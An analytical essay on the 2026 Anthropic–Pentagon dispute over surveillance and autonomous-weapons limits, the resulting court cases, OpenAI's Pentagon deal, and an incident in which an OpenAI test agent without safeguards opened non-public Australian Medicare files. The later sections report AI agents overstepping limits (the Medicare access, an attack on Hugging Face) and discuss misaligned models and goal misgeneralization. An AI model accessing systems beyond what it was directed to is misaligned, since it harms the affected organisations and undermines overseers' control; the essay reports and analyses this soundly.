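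Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He also acknowledged that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

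The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should limit what the armed forces do, rather than a supplier's terms of service. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, namely mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

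Michael later gave a more practical version on CNBC, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He said the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a product they can't use for their work is a supply chain risk. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much more than the two bans in the court record cover. He may have had other versions of the terms in mind.

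Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure how they will be able to use it.

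### From deadline to blacklist

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, were among those who met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's undisputed account in the California court's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

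Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied that it had negotiated in good faith and had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the talks (Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026)).

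The order soon affected agencies outside the dispute. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the State Department began cancelling its arrangements. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

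### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, citing the risks of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

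The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, or that it could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them.

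The order of events supports her. Hegseth announced the designation three days before Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He probably wouldn't have written this to a company he expected to sabotage the military's weapons.

The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic has admitted that it trains Claude not to do certain things. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's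 good intentions, but held that the law applies to a company's actions regardless of its motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor does not pose this kind of risk by openly and honestly enforcing its restrictions (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic says the majority has turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). That concern has some merit, since OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. But the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, and those companies had no such dispute.

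Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it.

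Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. According to CNBC, the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April Amodei discussed Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws, with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, a few hours after Trump's order. According to Nextgov, OpenAI said the Pentagon had accepted the limits Anthropic had wanted, a ban on surveillance of US citizens and a human presence in autonomous weapons. But The Information reported that the agreement seemed to include at least some terms Anthropic had rejected.

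Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose a contract allows all lawful uses of a supplier's model but bars unlawful surveillance. The supplier can say the contract bans surveillance, and the Pentagon can say it has given up nothing. Such a ban would prohibit only what the law already prohibits, and Amodei's complaint was that existing law is too weak. In a memo to his employees that day, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". After the memo leaked to the press, Anthropic published his apology for it.

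Current and former OpenAI employees also objected publicly, and customers began deleting the ChatGPT app. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI said it had amended the contract to rule out domestic surveillance that uses commercially obtained data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, added that the Pentagon had affirmed its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services.

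The amendment addressed a gap. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell these records. A government agency would need a warrant to get a person's movements from a phone company, yet agencies have sometimes been able to buy similar information from a broker. Until recently, a shortage of analysts limited what they could do with millions of such records, but an AI model could sort through them and describe the habits of everyone in a city. Altman's assurance was narrower than it may sound, because the CIA, for instance, is not part of the Pentagon.

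Altman, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak then tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail. They were a sensible choice because Mulligan knew the law and the customer, and Barak had worked on safety and was more likely to have the researchers' trust. Mulligan replied to Noam Brown that the contract did not cover intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, which was consistent with Altman's public assurance.

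But OpenAI already had Mulligan and Sasha Baker before it signed. Either its negotiators overlooked commercially obtained data or they knew about it and accepted the risk. The second seems more likely, because purchases of such data had been controversial in Washington for years. If so, it took objections from employees and customers, rather than in-house expertise, to change the contract.

Some employees of competing companies supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people from major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's measures would discourage open debate among those who best understand the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in a personal capacity. Far fewer people signed these briefs than the roughly 4,000 who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, but the OpenAI employees were supporting a competitor against their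 own employer's new customer.

### Did Anthropic misjudge its customer?

Anthropic had people who knew the Pentagon, including a head of national security and a council of former officials, but it may still have handled the Pentagon badly. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A missile that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 90 seconds, leaving little time for a call. A former naval officer would have told Anthropic to write the exceptions into the contract in advance, starting with missile and drone defence.

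This is Michael's account, and Anthropic says it has never wanted a part in operational decisions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. An executive at a software firm might ask such a question out of curiosity about a customer, but an official who already suspected the company of wanting a veto took it as an attempt to exercise one.

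Anthropic's public campaign may have done more damage. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed them with the New York Times in February, while he and Michael were still exchanging drafts. Both sides were talking to the press, and Amodei was entitled to say what he thought. But if Lin is right that the punishment was mainly for the criticism, a quieter company might have lost the contract without being blacklisted.

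By 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic directly what would happen, so ignorance was no longer a plausible explanation. Experience probably wouldn't have helped anyone predict this earlier, because the government normally reserves the designation for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials all filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, joined its supporters in October (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Anthropic's council includes people with similar backgrounds, and if Anthropic had asked them in January, many would probably have said that its position was reasonable.

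They know the Pentagon as an institution, but to understand how Trump and Hegseth respond to public defiance, Anthropic needed somebody close to the current administration. Michael himself used to be an executive at Uber, so this was not simply a case of engineers failing to understand soldiers.

### Was it a disagreement over values?

Even perfect diplomacy would not have settled who decides the limits on military use. The Pentagon's spokesman denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had banned. If so, the bans would have restricted the military little in practice, and it rejected them because it would not let a supplier set limits on lawful operations. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose.

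Knowing the other side better doesn't settle a disagreement of this kind. An expert could have told Amodei that the Pentagon would never accept a supplier's veto, and Amodei might still have preferred to lose the contract. His offers to help the Pentagon replace Claude suggest that he was willing to lose it.

The two sides nearly agreed, which is a problem for this explanation. They exchanged contract language for three months, and even after the designation Michael still thought they were close. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits in their agreement. Perhaps OpenAI's wording left the final decision with the Pentagon, in which case the difference in values was real but small enough for lawyers to find wording that both sides could accept.

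### Or over how far to trust the models?

CNAS's *Off Target* (March 2026) argued that the confrontation arose partly from different views on how to deal with unreliable and misaligned models in military use. (A model is misaligned when it pursues something its makers did not intend.) CNAS's head, Richard Fontaine, is a trustee and adviser of Anthropic, so CNAS is not a neutral observer. But the documents support its claim on weapons. Amodei did not reject autonomous weapons on principle. Under its AI strategy, by contrast, the Pentagon accepts imperfect alignment because it considers moving too slowly the greater risk.

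CNAS argues that ordinary testing may not be enough. Even conventional software has killed allied troops. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace the rules in such software, but nobody can read a neural network's behaviour from its code. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had passed every test during training because going right had always led to the coin. In war, many situations arise that nobody rehearsed, and an enemy will try to create more of them.

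Expertise could have made a practical difference here. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly attacks fewer than one target in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Anthropic can run a model that often, but it doesn't know which trials resemble combat. The Pentagon does, and it has decades of experience testing weapons. The joint research Amodei offered would have combined these abilities, and both sides could have agreed on a test result that would end the ban.

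The Pentagon had its own doubts about reliability. In his memo, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Claude might contain hidden biases. Lin replied that this applies to every such model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others. Baker, at OpenAI, also said in April that no large language model was foolproof. The Pentagon and both companies therefore distrusted the models to some degree, but they disagreed over whether to restrict the military's use of them, as Anthropic wanted, or who could supply them, as the Pentagon wanted.

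Reliability explains much less of the dispute over surveillance. Amodei did worry that Claude would collect too much, but he argued mainly that the law had gaps, which a perfectly reliable model would make more dangerous. Tests might eventually have settled the dispute over the weapons ban, but the surveillance ban needed a different solution because the disagreement was about what a democracy should permit. A better understanding of the people in charge might have helped most in limiting the punishment.

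### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI's trouble in Australia began early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), during an internal test of a model without the usual safeguards. While researching medical spending, the model opened non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had seen personal information or patients' records.

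Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | at least 29 |
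| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 1 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | 8 |

The first delay is easier to excuse because OpenAI did not know about the incident until it reviewed billions of old training and test runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. The next four weeks of delay are harder to defend because by then the company knew its model had been inside a foreign government's system.

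OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Researchers normally use such an address to report flaws they find in somebody else's website, but in this case OpenAI's own model had used the flaw. A former diplomat or intelligence officer would probably also have telephoned the national cyber security coordinator, and perhaps the embassy. The Australian side was slow too, taking until 15 September to confirm the flaw and several more days to tell the prime minister's office.

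### What OpenAI told parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised at once, saying that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)).

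He said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had since learned that it is better to tell people something even with only partial information, and to use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about it. He blamed the novelty of the situation and did not mention a shortage of staff or expertise.

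Reporting a breach before all the facts are in was an established practice, even though a breach by an AI agent was new. European data protection law gives a company 72 hours to notify the authorities after it discovers a leak of personal data, and allows it to send the details later. That law did not apply here, but any experienced security officer would know the principle. OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2023, when it decided not to tell the FBI that a hacker had entered its messaging system.

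By September 2026 OpenAI employed Baker, Mulligan and a security staff with long experience of government, and had a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked them about the Medicare incident during those four weeks. If nobody did, the company had the right people but no rule requiring staff to consult them; otherwise, they either recommended waiting or were overruled. The former officials OpenAI is known to have hired also come mostly from the American government, and may not have known whom to call in Canberra.

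Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. The company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will add monitoring while it trains new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, in which its models search about 50 petabytes of data. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

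Most of these measures deal with finding and reporting incidents. Kwon did not say who at OpenAI now decides which government to call, or how quickly that person hears from the engineers. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The Australian government is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome that.
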